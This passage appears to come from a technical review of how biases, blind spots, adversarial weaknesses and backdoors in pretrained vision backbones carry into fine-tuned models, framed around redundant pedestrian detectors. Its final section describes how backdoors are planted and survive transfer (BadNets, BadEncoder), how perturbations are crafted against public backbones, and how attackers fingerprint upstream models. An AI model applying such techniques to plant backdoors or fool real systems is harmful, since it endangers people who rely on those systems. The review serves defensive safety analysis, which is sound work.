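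With a frozen backbone, the square consistently caused more errors in models whose upstream model had been trained on it. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. Marking a small share of the dog pictures was enough to produce the effect, and marking more did not make the final models consistently more sensitive. When Salman and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other network designs, the bias again survived with frozen backbones, but under full fine-tuning it affected these networks less than it had the ResNet-18.

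They then tried to correct the bias by adding squares to the fine-tuning pictures at random, so that a square no longer predicted any category. This worked with full fine-tuning, but only partly with a frozen backbone. A likely reason is that the square alters features the new head needs for recognising objects, so the head cannot ignore the square without losing those features.

A second experiment used a cue that occurs naturally. The team trained a model to tell dogs from cats using pictures from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, chosen so that people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of 485 dogs and 485 cats with no people in view. With either kind of fine-tuning, a person in the picture still strongly affected the model's answers. A model that had never seen people in training was also slightly sensitive to them, which the team attributes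 to other objects in the pictures.

For the third experiment, Salman and colleagues trained models to classify faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as young or old. They used these numbers of photographs:

| Training data | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased upstream set | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Balanced upstream set | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
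| Fine-tuning, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With all three fine-tuning sets, models from the biased upstream set depended more on gender than models from the balanced one, even with equal numbers of men and women and full fine-tuning, the combination that had removed the bias toward the yellow square. It may be harder for a model to discard gender while keeping age because both show in the same parts of a face, whereas the square is separate from the object in the picture.

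### Biases already present in ordinary checkpoints

Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow disc or a chain pattern over ImageNet pictures of other things and confirmed that this shifted a standard pretrained model's predictions towards the matching ImageNet category, tennis ball or chain-link fence. They then fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10, which has neither category, and pasted the same cues over the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The cues shifted the fine-tuned models' predictions heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 categories, whether or not the backbone had been frozen. They hardly changed the predictions of models trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights.

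This is stronger evidence than the planted square, because nobody had altered the upstream data. But chain patterns pasted over whole pictures are rare, and the experiment does not show how many ordinary errors the bias causes. It also compares a pretrained model with an unpretrained one, not with a model from another checkpoint. Associating chain patterns with fences can help any network classify ImageNet pictures, so a second checkpoint pretrained on the same pictures may well have the same bias.

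A bias can also appear in images quite unlike the upstream data. Transformers contain attention heads, which determine how much each patch of an image contributes to the features (they are unrelated to a channel's output head). Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head in an ImageNet-pretrained transformer that gave more weight to text in the corner of chest X-rays, such as hospital labels, than to the lungs. It did this on 123 of 200 X-rays, and still did so on 121 of those 123 after the researchers fine-tuned every layer. Two other transformers had similar attention heads.

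The effect on diagnoses is unclear. The researchers fine-tuned on only 200 images, and they measured where the model attended, not its errors. When they switched off the attention head in two fine-tuned classifiers, diagnoses changed no more often on the affected X-rays than on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with the text having had no influence on the diagnosis.

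### How much new data a correction takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about corrections. They fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 models to recognise 11 attributes of CelebA faces, using 1,024 images for each. Before fine-tuning, one model had learned to classify people by gender, which should make it rely on gender later, and three control models had learned other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the model reports an attribute in people who lack it.

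For seven of the 11 attributes, the gender-trained checkpoint led to no more bias than the controls did. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) it led to more. Models were more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to see than gender. More data reduced the effect, which disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags.

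Wang and Russakovsky then changed the make-up of the fine-tuning data without enlarging it. In their eye-bag test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. They fine-tuned MoCo, a publicly available pretrained model, on sets with different shares of women and kept the test set fixed. AUC in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random face with eye bags above a random one without them. A negative difference means more false positives for men.

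| Women among fine-tuning faces with eye bags | How the share changed | AUC | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unchanged | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | Different images | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | Different images | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 30% | Existing images reweighted | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | Existing images reweighted | 0.86 | −0.17 |

If 500 of the training faces have eye bags, raising the share of women among them from 20% to 30% means replacing 50 men with 50 women. That removes about two-fifths of the difference without measurably lowering AUC. Weighting the existing images of women more heavily needs no new photographs but works less well. Results on COCO were noisier, though for recognising chairs a shift from 20% to 40% reduced a small difference from −0.024 to −0.002 without lowering AUC.

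The same approach helped when some forms of an object were rare in the upstream model's training data, a problem closer to a car's difficulty with unusual road users. Wang and Russakovsky tested recognition of household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes around the world at many income levels. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, an ImageNet checkpoint reached 8.4% accuracy and a checkpoint pretrained on more geographically varied pictures reached 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more of its images, brought the ImageNet checkpoint to 21.7%. In this case, adding a few relevant images improved accuracy more than using a better upstream model did, although accuracy was low throughout.

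Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can be only part of the explanation, because the gender bias in Salman's face models also survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. The two groups also asked different questions. Salman and colleagues tested whether starting from a biased upstream model rather than an unbiased one leaves any trace, while Wang and Russakovsky tested whether a modest correction removes most of the bias, so both can be right about the same model. Freezing layers does not always prevent correction. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer, on the far larger full CelebA set, helped to overcome biases of this kind.

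### Why the developer has to know the bias first

Wang and Russakovsky had to know that gender was the problem before they could raise the share of women with eye bags. They also needed gender labels for the photographs, and they had to compare errors between men and women to see whether the change had worked. A carmaker would need equivalent labels and comparisons for each bias in its backbone. If the backbone treats chain patterns as evidence against a pedestrian, the remedy is to add pictures of pedestrians behind fences, but the carmaker could not tell from average accuracy that fences were the problem.

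*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that ordinary testing can miss a model's shortcuts when the test images contain the same correlation as the training images. The paper proposes searching a frozen model's features for likely biases without bias labels, and reports that suppressing the biases found this way helped on two of the three standard image sets tested.

Guessing which misleading cue a model relies on is risky. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested correction methods for frozen features on UrbanCars, a benchmark of car pictures with two misleading cues, the background and a second object. Methods that relied on a language model to name the cue did worse than a plain linear classifier with no correction.

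A known bias can also vary between kinds of pictures. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) measured social biases in 29 versions of CLIP. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole photo collection had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. A developer who measures a backbone's bias on daytime street scenes may therefore learn little about the same bias at night.

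### When the new task matters more than the checkpoint

Upstream biases may not carry over in proportion, so a less biased checkpoint will not necessarily give a less biased channel. Ramos and colleagues tested this with ten CLIP models of similar accuracy. They connected each one to the same language model, kept both frozen and trained only a small network between them to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They then compared upstream and downstream bias in 28 combinations of measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

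With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The result is also compatible with all ten models having passed on similar biases. Ramos and colleagues offer another explanation, that the combined systems become alike because each connecting network has to translate into the features of the same language model. The average similarity between the models' features rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it.

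Position bias also seems to depend mostly on the new data. A model has this bias when its answer depends on where something appears in the image. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measured it as the share of influence on a transformer's output that comes from position information rather than image content. A small checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2. They fine-tuned it on five image collections and also trained the same architecture on each from random weights. The fine-tuned models were slightly less biased than the others.

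The checkpoint had a position bias, but starting from it did not increase the bias of the final models. Bruintjes and van Gemert speculate that a pretrained model has trouble readjusting to where objects appear in the new data, and so makes less use of position. They trained each model only once, so a small difference could be due to chance. Relying on position can also help. When the task was to read the middle digit in photographs of house numbers, models without position information did much worse.

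Car cameras are mounted in fixed positions, so pedestrians mostly appear in one horizontal band of the image. Two channels trained on such images could both learn to neglect the rest of the frame, even if they started from different checkpoints. Varying the driving data would reduce this bias more effectively than adding a second backbone.

### Repairs made upstream

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether an upstream repair survives fine-tuning in hate-speech detectors, which often flag harmless sentences because they mention a group such as Muslims. The team fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on posts from the social network Gab, with a penalty for relying on the names of groups. They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole model on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with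 no penalty. To measure the remaining bias, they used 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention such groups:

| How the Stormfront detector was built | Harmless sentences it flagged |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned directly from RoBERTa | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuned on Gab first, without the penalty | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned on Gab first, with the penalty | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned directly, with the penalty on Stormfront | 16.3% |

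The second and third rows isolate the effect of the repair, which removed about a fifth of the false alarms. Results for the directly fine-tuned detectors in the first and last rows varied widely between training runs. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an upstream repair is less effective than one on the final task.

The repair also failed in some settings. On a test of whether a model links pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype, fine-tuning first on short biographies produced more bias than direct fine-tuning, and the repair undid only part of the increase. An upstream model repaired for two biases at once did not reliably reduce the group-name bias in a detector for Gab posts. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* found upstream repairs mostly ineffective. These mixed results conflict with that finding less sharply than the titles suggest, and the successful repair came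 from a task very similar to the final one.

Jin and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the success. After the repair, the detector gave group names little importance, and the gradient of that importance was also small, so the first steps of fine-tuning hardly changed it. A bias may persist for a similar reason if the new data doesn't act on it. A developer who relies on a repair to work in both channels should test it in each, because one channel's fine-tuning data may preserve the repair while the other's may not.

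### Two channels with the same inherited bias

The linear example extends directly to two channels. Let both start from weights w, and let fine-tuning add a to the first channel's weights and b to the second's. Each addition lies in the span of that channel's own images. For a cue v at right angles to both spans,

(w + a) · v = (w + b) · v = w · v.

If neither channel's fine-tuning images include the cue behind an upstream bias, both channels keep the full bias, however else their data differ. If only the first channel's images include the cue, fine-tuning can correct that channel while the second keeps the bias. If both sets of images include it, both channels can lose the bias, unless the cue is misleading in both sets.

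Salman and colleagues provide the nearest experimental evidence. They fine-tuned ImageNet models on birds, flowers, food, indoor and outdoor scenes, and CIFAR-10, and the chain pattern skewed the answers in all five tasks. Fine-tuning on different data did not remove the bias, since none of the data addressed it. They did not count how often two models erred on the same picture. Each model had a new head, and the answer that the pattern favours depends on the new task, so the pattern might make one channel miss a pedestrian and the other report one that isn't there. Two channels that both learn to detect pedestrians from similar labels are more likely to err in the same direction.

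Correcting one channel can be enough to prevent most joint failures from a given bias. Let 1 pedestrian in 1,000 stand behind a chain-link fence, and count only the misses among those pedestrians. The number that both channels miss can never exceed the number missed by the better channel:

| Channel A misses | Channel B misses | Both miss, per million of all pedestrians, if misses behind fences are independent | Both miss, at most |
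|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 25% | 25% | 63 | 250 |
| 5% | 50% | 25 | 50 |

In this illustration, thoroughly correcting one channel prevents more joint misses than halving the bias in both. But it leaves the car with poor protection behind fences whenever channel A is out of service.

Fine-tuning the channels on separate data raises the odds that at least one is trained on a rare cue. If a cue appears in 1 of 100,000 images, a collection of 50,000 has a 61% chance of missing it, and two independent collections of that size have a 37% chance of both missing it. But a single example will rarely be enough, since Wang and Russakovsky's models needed hundreds or thousands of images before the choice of checkpoint stopped mattering. Two collections from the same fleet, in the same cities and with the same annotation rules, are also far from independent, so both may lack the images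 that would correct the bias.

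## Inherited blind spots

A backbone has a blind spot when its features stay the same whether or not some detail is present. A head can't learn to detect that detail from those features, so two channels that receive the same features from one frozen backbone share all its blind spots, however different their heads are. Bias is often easier to correct, because the backbone registers a misleading cue and a developer with the right data can often teach the channel to rely on it less. In practice it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from a blind spot, because the features may contain information that the rest of the channel doesn't use.

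### Why no head can recover a missing difference

Write f for a frozen backbone and h for a head, so that the channel's output for an image x is h(f(x)). In the earlier example, image a shows a pedestrian in dark clothes and image b an empty verge. If f(a) = f(b), then

h(f(a)) = h(f(b))

for every possible h. A larger head, or one trained on more data, still computes its output from the same numbers. It must be wrong about one of the two images.

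With the usual classification loss, the best output for a given set of features is the proportion of training images with those features that show a pedestrian. If 1 in 1,000 of those images does, every well-trained head gives a probability of about 0.001, and both channels miss the pedestrian when there is one. The developer could make one channel report a pedestrian whenever these features occur, but the car would then brake for 999 empty verges for every pedestrian.

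Real blind spots are often a matter of degree, because two images seldom have exactly equal features. If the features differ slightly, a linear head can separate the images by giving the difference a large weight, but this also amplifies camera noise and other irrelevant variation.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

In 2023, most open models that answered questions about pictures combined a language model with CLIP's image encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pictures that CLIP confuses. They compared pictures by the cosine similarity of their feature vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. From ImageNet and a collection of web pictures, they selected pairs that scored above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Such a pair probably differs in some visible way that CLIP's features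 barely reflect.

The team inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25% on pairs, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. Scores below the guessing rate fit the identical-features argument, since a model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets half the questions right but none of the pairs.

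Tong and colleagues also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP-type models with more training data did better on only two patterns, the colour of objects and their state. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are built on CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. But nine patterns are few for a correlation, and some may be hard for any encoder.

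The team then gave LLaVA, an earlier version of LLaVA-1.5, features from DINOv2 as well:

| Features the language model received | Pairs correct | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| Weighted sum, 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |

Adding a differently trained encoder provided new information, but every version still scored below the guessing rate. Interleaving the two encoders' features raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 24.7% to 28.0%. The improvement from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 was much larger and didn't require a second encoder, as LLaVA scored 6.0% with CLIP at the same image resolution. LLaVA-1.5 had a better language model and more training data, so CLIP's features probably already contained much of the missing detail.

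The search finds only differences that DINOv2 detects, so it would miss any pair that both encoders confuse.

### Details outside the summary vector

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, examined how much detail CLIP's encoder retains. When CLIP matches pictures to captions, it reduces each picture to one summary vector. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same frozen encoder but reads 576 vectors, one for each patch of the picture. The researchers tested both on pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another:

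| Model | Single pictures correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own matching | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by the team | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the summary vector | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

CLIP's own scores look like those of a model with a complete blind spot, with about half the single pictures right and almost none of the pairs. Yet LLaVA-1.5 solved nearly all the pairs with the same encoder, so the patch vectors did record left and right. On the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, CLIP's own matching got 14.0% of pairs right, while three models that read its patch vectors got between 30.7% and 50.0%. (These scores use a different method from the earlier ones.)

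Li, Koh and Du point out that the original search compared only summary vectors. Even those vectors were not identical, since a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. A CLIP-blind pair is therefore only a candidate for a blind spot.

The identical-features argument applies to whatever features a head receives. If one channel reads only a summary vector and the other reads the patches, they can have different blind spots even though they share a frozen backbone. Driving systems may well use the richer features. The planner in *The Constant Eye* (2026) receives a grid of features from a frozen DINOv3. Its developers train only an adapter and the heads, and freeze the backbone to keep the planner from exploiting visual shortcuts. The argument would apply in full only if two road scenes matched in every cell of the grid, but freezing would then also prevent the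 planner from recovering the detail that distinguishes them.

### Wrong answers shared by models with different encoders

The 2024 scores are a poor guide to current models, but newer models still make simple visual mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that people find easy. The best, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three attempts, and no model exceeded 27.5% on counting. The benchmark excludes questions that models already answered reliably, so these results don't give general error rates. They also don't show whether the mistakes begin in the encoder.

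In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) replaced the pictured object that a question asked about with an unrelated one. Six open models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene may have made the original object seem likely, as a baseball field suggests a glove.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) checked whether different models are insensitive to the same pictures. He blurred the part of the picture that each question was about and measured how much a model's next-word probabilities changed. The test covered six models with four image encoders. Depending on the model and benchmark, the probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of questions. Models from different families tended to be insensitive to the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.51 within families.

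Out of roughly 1,000 questions, 11 were among the fifth to which each of three models was least sensitive and were also answered confidently but wrongly by all three. Each of these models has its own encoder. The number is small, but it is more than chance would produce. If the three fifths were unrelated, they would share only about 8 questions, including those the models answered correctly. Some of the 11 could still have faulty reference answers, like those that Chen's audit of mathematics questions found.

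The encoders had registered the blur, but the language models mostly did not act on it, so the cause was apparently not a blind spot in the strict sense. On 83 pictures where blurring hardly affected one of the models, Zhang trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features to tell blurred pictures from clear ones. These classifiers were right 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' preferred answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the pictures.

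This test does not rule out all blind spots, because detecting blur is easier than telling which object it has hidden. Insensitivity to blur is also not always a fault. On the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, one model's error rate was 15% where it was least sensitive to blurring and 25% where it was most sensitive.

Even so, two channels with different backbones can fail to use the same visual evidence. Similar training methods might cause this, as Zhang suggests. Similar expectations that the language models learned from text might also cause it, and replacing the backbone in one channel would not remove those expectations. They matter less for a channel whose head draws boxes around objects without using a language model.

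### What fine-tuning can restore

Full fine-tuning can create a difference in the features where there was none before. Consider a network with two inputs, one for an upright shape and one for legs. A pedestrian is (1, 1) and a post is (1, 0). The backbone computes a single feature,

z = shape + b · legs,

and pretraining has left b at 0, so z is 1 for both. The head computes the probability of a pedestrian as σ(z − 1), which is 0.5 for both. If the training data contain equal numbers of pedestrians and posts, no head can do better while the backbone is frozen.

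In one step of full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 1, each image changes b by

(label − probability) · legs.

The pedestrian changes b by (1 − 0.5) · 1 = 0.5, and the post changes it by 0. The changes to the other weights cancel out. The probability for the pedestrian rises to σ(0.5), or about 62%, while the probability for the post stays at 50%. But if no training image shows legs, b stays at 0, like the weight for yellow squares in the earlier example, and the blind spot remains.

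Real encoders also need suitable examples. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) found that CLIP models have knowledge gaps for particular kinds of object, and that fine-tuning on similar pictures greatly reduces these gaps. Adding unsuitable data may help little. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), two CLIP models got 12.6% and 17.8% of confusing pairs right before further training, and a version trained further on COCO captions got 17.0%. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" provides no training signal about which way the dog faces.

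A model may fail to learn a distinction even when its training data contain and reward it. Li, Koh and Du trained CLIP with deliberately wrong captions that swapped "left" and "right". With its encoder frozen, CLIP still got only about 1% of left–right pairs correct. Unfreezing the encoder of SigLIP, a similar model, did not help either. The training objective can matter as much as the data. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's encoder to capture more visual detail, and the fine-tuned encoder clearly outperformed the original on the nine patterns.

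Fine-tuning cannot restore information lost before the model's first layer, such as a distant pedestrian who disappears when the camera image is shrunk. The developer has to keep a higher resolution in at least one channel.

### Evidence from roads and robots

*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) shows that small models can fail on questions about objects within 20 metres, including a pedestrian directly in front of the car. People could answer these questions at a glance. The fault could lie in the encoder or in how the language model uses the encoder's features. Only an encoder fault would necessarily affect another channel built on the same frozen encoder.

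Frozen backbones can also make perception more reliable in difficult conditions. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) cites several driving methods that use a frozen DINOv2 to cope better with bad weather. Better features in rain could reduce misses in both channels that share the backbone, but both would still miss any pedestrian those features fail to capture. The underwater robot in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) combines a camera and a frozen DINOv2 with a sonar that has its own encoder, so the sonar might still detect an object that the camera's features no longer capture.

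No published study seems to have searched for road scenes that a pretrained backbone confuses and then counted how often two channels built on it both fail. A carmaker could do this with its own recordings by finding pairs of frames, one with a pedestrian and one without, that have nearly identical features. It could then train a new head to tell them apart. If the new head works on frames it was not trained on, the features contain the difference and the original heads fail to use it. If the new head fails, the features may lack the difference, or the head may be too simple to extract it.

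## Inherited adversarial weaknesses and backdoors

A shared backbone also lets an attacker look for failures in both channels by studying one model. Many popular backbones are public, so anyone can download the weights and search for inputs that the features misrepresent, without seeing the products derived from those weights. The attacker can then try those inputs on the products.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for people to notice, designed to make a network err. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has trained into a network. The network works normally until a chosen mark, the trigger, appears in the input, like the yellow square that Salman and colleagues planted. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) compare perturbations to bugs in a model no one has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately.

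### Making one image look like another to the backbone

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, attacked image classifiers built on an upstream model they knew, without seeing the classifiers' own weights. As with blind spots, no head can tell apart two images that have the same frozen features. Here the attacker creates such a pair rather than finding one, by slightly altering one image until its frozen features match those of another. In practice the match is only approximate, because the alteration has to stay small.

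The team tested four classifiers, each adapted in the way that gave the best accuracy for its task:

| Task | Frozen layers | Attacker obtains a chosen wrong answer | Attacker obtains any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked less well when more of the network had changed since pretraining. But the tasks, the upstream models and the permitted size of the alteration also varied, so the table does not isolate the effect of freezing. The last column is more relevant for a pedestrian detector, since any wrong answer can mean a missed pedestrian.

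Wang and colleagues also tried perturbations that fooled the upstream model's own final layer, but fewer than 0.3% of them fooled the adapted classifiers. The classifiers had inherited a weakness in the features, which attacks on the upstream model's original predictions did not exploit.

### Results on current encoders

Newer encoders have the same problem, though to very different degrees. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors that judge whether a picture is a photograph or the product of an AI image generator. Each detector had a small head on a frozen backbone: CLIP, DINOv2 or Swin, another transformer. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the backbone but not the head, and who trains a substitute head for the same task. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures that the detector got wrong after the attack:

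| Detector's backbone | Attacker knows the whole detector | Attacker knows only the backbone | Perturbation designed for another backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | about 56% (Swin), 31% (DINOv2) |
| Swin | 100% | 99% | about 56% (CLIP), 28% (DINOv2) |
| DINOv2 | 62% | 56% | 8% to 10% |

Keeping the head secret gave CLIP and Swin almost no protection. The attack on CLIP succeeded at least 98% of the time whether the head had one, two or three layers.

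The title slightly overstates the result, because the attacker also has to know the task. When Musso and colleagues disturbed the backbone's features without a substitute head, the attack succeeded only 50% of the time on CLIP, 51% on Swin and 28% on DINOv2. When they trained the substitute head on different images from the detector's, without knowing which augmentations the detector's developers had used, success on CLIP fell to 70%. They suggest that DINOv2 resists the attack better because of how it was pretrained, but they did not test this.

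Giving two channels different tasks may not protect them. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, report that an attack designed without reference to any task disrupted classification, captioning, image retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation on CLIP and other vision transformers. Such carry-over is not automatic, though. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on the encoder of SAM, a model that outlines objects in images, because researchers had barely checked whether those attacks worked on models derived from SAM. According to the title, the paper's own attack causes failures in such models.

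### Why early features matter after full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every layer, but not equally. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much the weights of three backbones changed and found that the earliest layers changed least. These layers respond to edges and textures, which are useful for almost any set of images, so they need little change for a new task. Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray networks fit this pattern, since their features stayed most alike in the early layers.

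A perturbation that causes strong, meaningless responses in the early layers can therefore obscure useful detail for every later layer, in any model that has kept those early layers mostly intact. The attacker doesn't need to know what the later layers do.

Ban and Dong computed one such perturbation per backbone, using only the pretrained weights and ImageNet pictures, and added it to the test images of ten fine-tuned classifiers. The average error rates were 72.2% for a ResNet-101, 77.8% for a ResNet-50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer. These rates include mistakes the classifiers would have made without the attack. They also vary a lot by task, and on house numbers the error rate under attack was 11% for the ResNet-101 and 95% for the ResNet-50.

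A comparison on ResNet-101 shows why the choice of layer matters. A standard attack on the model's final answers caused errors on 88% of ImageNet pictures but only 44% of pictures in the ten new tasks. The simplest version of the early-layer attack caused errors on 37% of ImageNet pictures and about 67% of pictures in the new tasks. A developer who tests only the upstream model could therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order for the new tasks.

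The results also seem to conflict with those for the flower classifier, on which Wang and colleagues had little success after full fine-tuning. But their attack had to imitate a particular other image, while Ban and Dong's only had to disrupt the features. The perturbation sizes and models also differed. Full fine-tuning may protect well against imitation but poorly against disruption.

### Backdoors that survive a change of task

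Gu and colleagues trained a detector of American traffic signs partly on pictures with a small mark, such as a yellow square, and a false label. One version misclassified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the mislabeled pictures. It also misclassified a real stop sign after the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

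They then acted as an unsuspecting customer who adapts such a detector to Swedish signs. For this test they used a version with a backdoor that produces random wrong answers. They kept the early, convolutional layers and retrained the last three from scratch on clean Swedish pictures:

| Upstream American detector | Accuracy on unmarked Swedish signs | Accuracy on marked Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
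| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| With backdoor | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| With backdoor, amplified 20-fold | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Adapting the network to another country's signs weakened the backdoor but did not remove it, and the adapted network still recognised most marked signs. The drop of 25 percentage points that Gu and colleagues give in their summary is the difference in accuracy on marked signs between the network without a backdoor and the one with the amplified backdoor. Amplifying the backdoor also made the network less accurate on unmarked signs, which a customer might notice.

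Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, obtained much stronger effects from an encoder pretrained without labels. They altered a finished encoder and then trained separate classifiers on its frozen features, using clean data. One altered encoder compromised three classifiers at once:

| Classifier | Accuracy with honest encoder | Accuracy with altered encoder | Marked images given the attacker's answer |
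|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 81.84% | 82.98% | 93.35% |
| House numbers | 58.50% | 69.74% | 100% |
| Everyday objects | 76.14% | 75.75% | 100% |

Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the tampering, and it rose for house numbers. These experiments used small images and a small network, but Jia and colleagues also report high attack success with altered copies of CLIP and of an encoder from Google.

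This is the closest published experiment to one backdoor in two channels, but each classifier had its own trigger, and the researchers did not count how often two classifiers failed on the same image. Two channels that detect pedestrians from the same frozen features would be easier to defeat together, because a single trigger that makes a pedestrian's features resemble those of an empty road would affect both.

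### What weakens the inheritance

Longer fine-tuning has no consistent effect. Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a classifier of ants and bees, but only briefly and with small steps. Their attack succeeded 87.4% of the time, almost as often as on a version with a frozen backbone (88.0%). They attribute this to how little the weights had changed. The attack is easier here than with flowers because, with only two categories, any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. Ban and Dong tested longer training on a set of everyday objects. Accuracy under attack fell from 55.0% after five passes through the data to 29.0% after nineteen, while ordinary accuracy rose from 95.4% to 97.0%. If the early layers hardly change, extra training is unlikely to remove their weakness, but this does not explain why accuracy under attack fell.

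Retraining that moves the features away from the upstream model's gives more protection. Wang and colleagues unfroze all the layers of the face and iris classifiers and added a penalty for staying too close to the original features. The attacker's rate of getting a chosen answer fell from 92.6% to 30.9% for faces and to 12.6% for irises. Accuracy dropped by 2.9 points for faces and rose by 2.7 for irises. But the attack still caused some wrong answer in 91% of face pictures and 95% of iris pictures, so the defence mostly took away the attacker's control over which mistake the classifier made. None of these experiments measured the effect of retraining the early layers alone.

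Keeping the upstream model secret helps only if the attacker cannot work out which one it is. In Musso and colleagues' experiments, attack success on CLIP fell from 100% to about 56% or 31% when the perturbation was designed for the wrong backbone. Wang and colleagues, however, identified the upstream model of all seven classifiers that had only their last layer changed. They did this by submitting a few specially made images and looking at the outputs, and could tell two releases of one Google model apart. The method failed on classifiers with more retrained layers, and on the face and iris classifiers after the defensive retraining. Secrecy is therefore weakest for frozen backbones, which are also the most exposed to attack. It also conflicts with safety assessment, because an assessor has to know which pretrained model each channel came from.

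Checking the weights can help against backdoors but not against perturbations. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released, which rules out tampering by someone who republished it but not by the publisher. Detecting the backdoor itself is harder. Jia and colleagues found that two established detection methods both missed their compromised classifiers, and that one of the methods, adapted to inspect encoders directly, had low accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports a backdoor that remained effective after defenders removed little-used parts of the network, retrained it or filtered its inputs. These results are five or more years old, and newer detection methods may do better.

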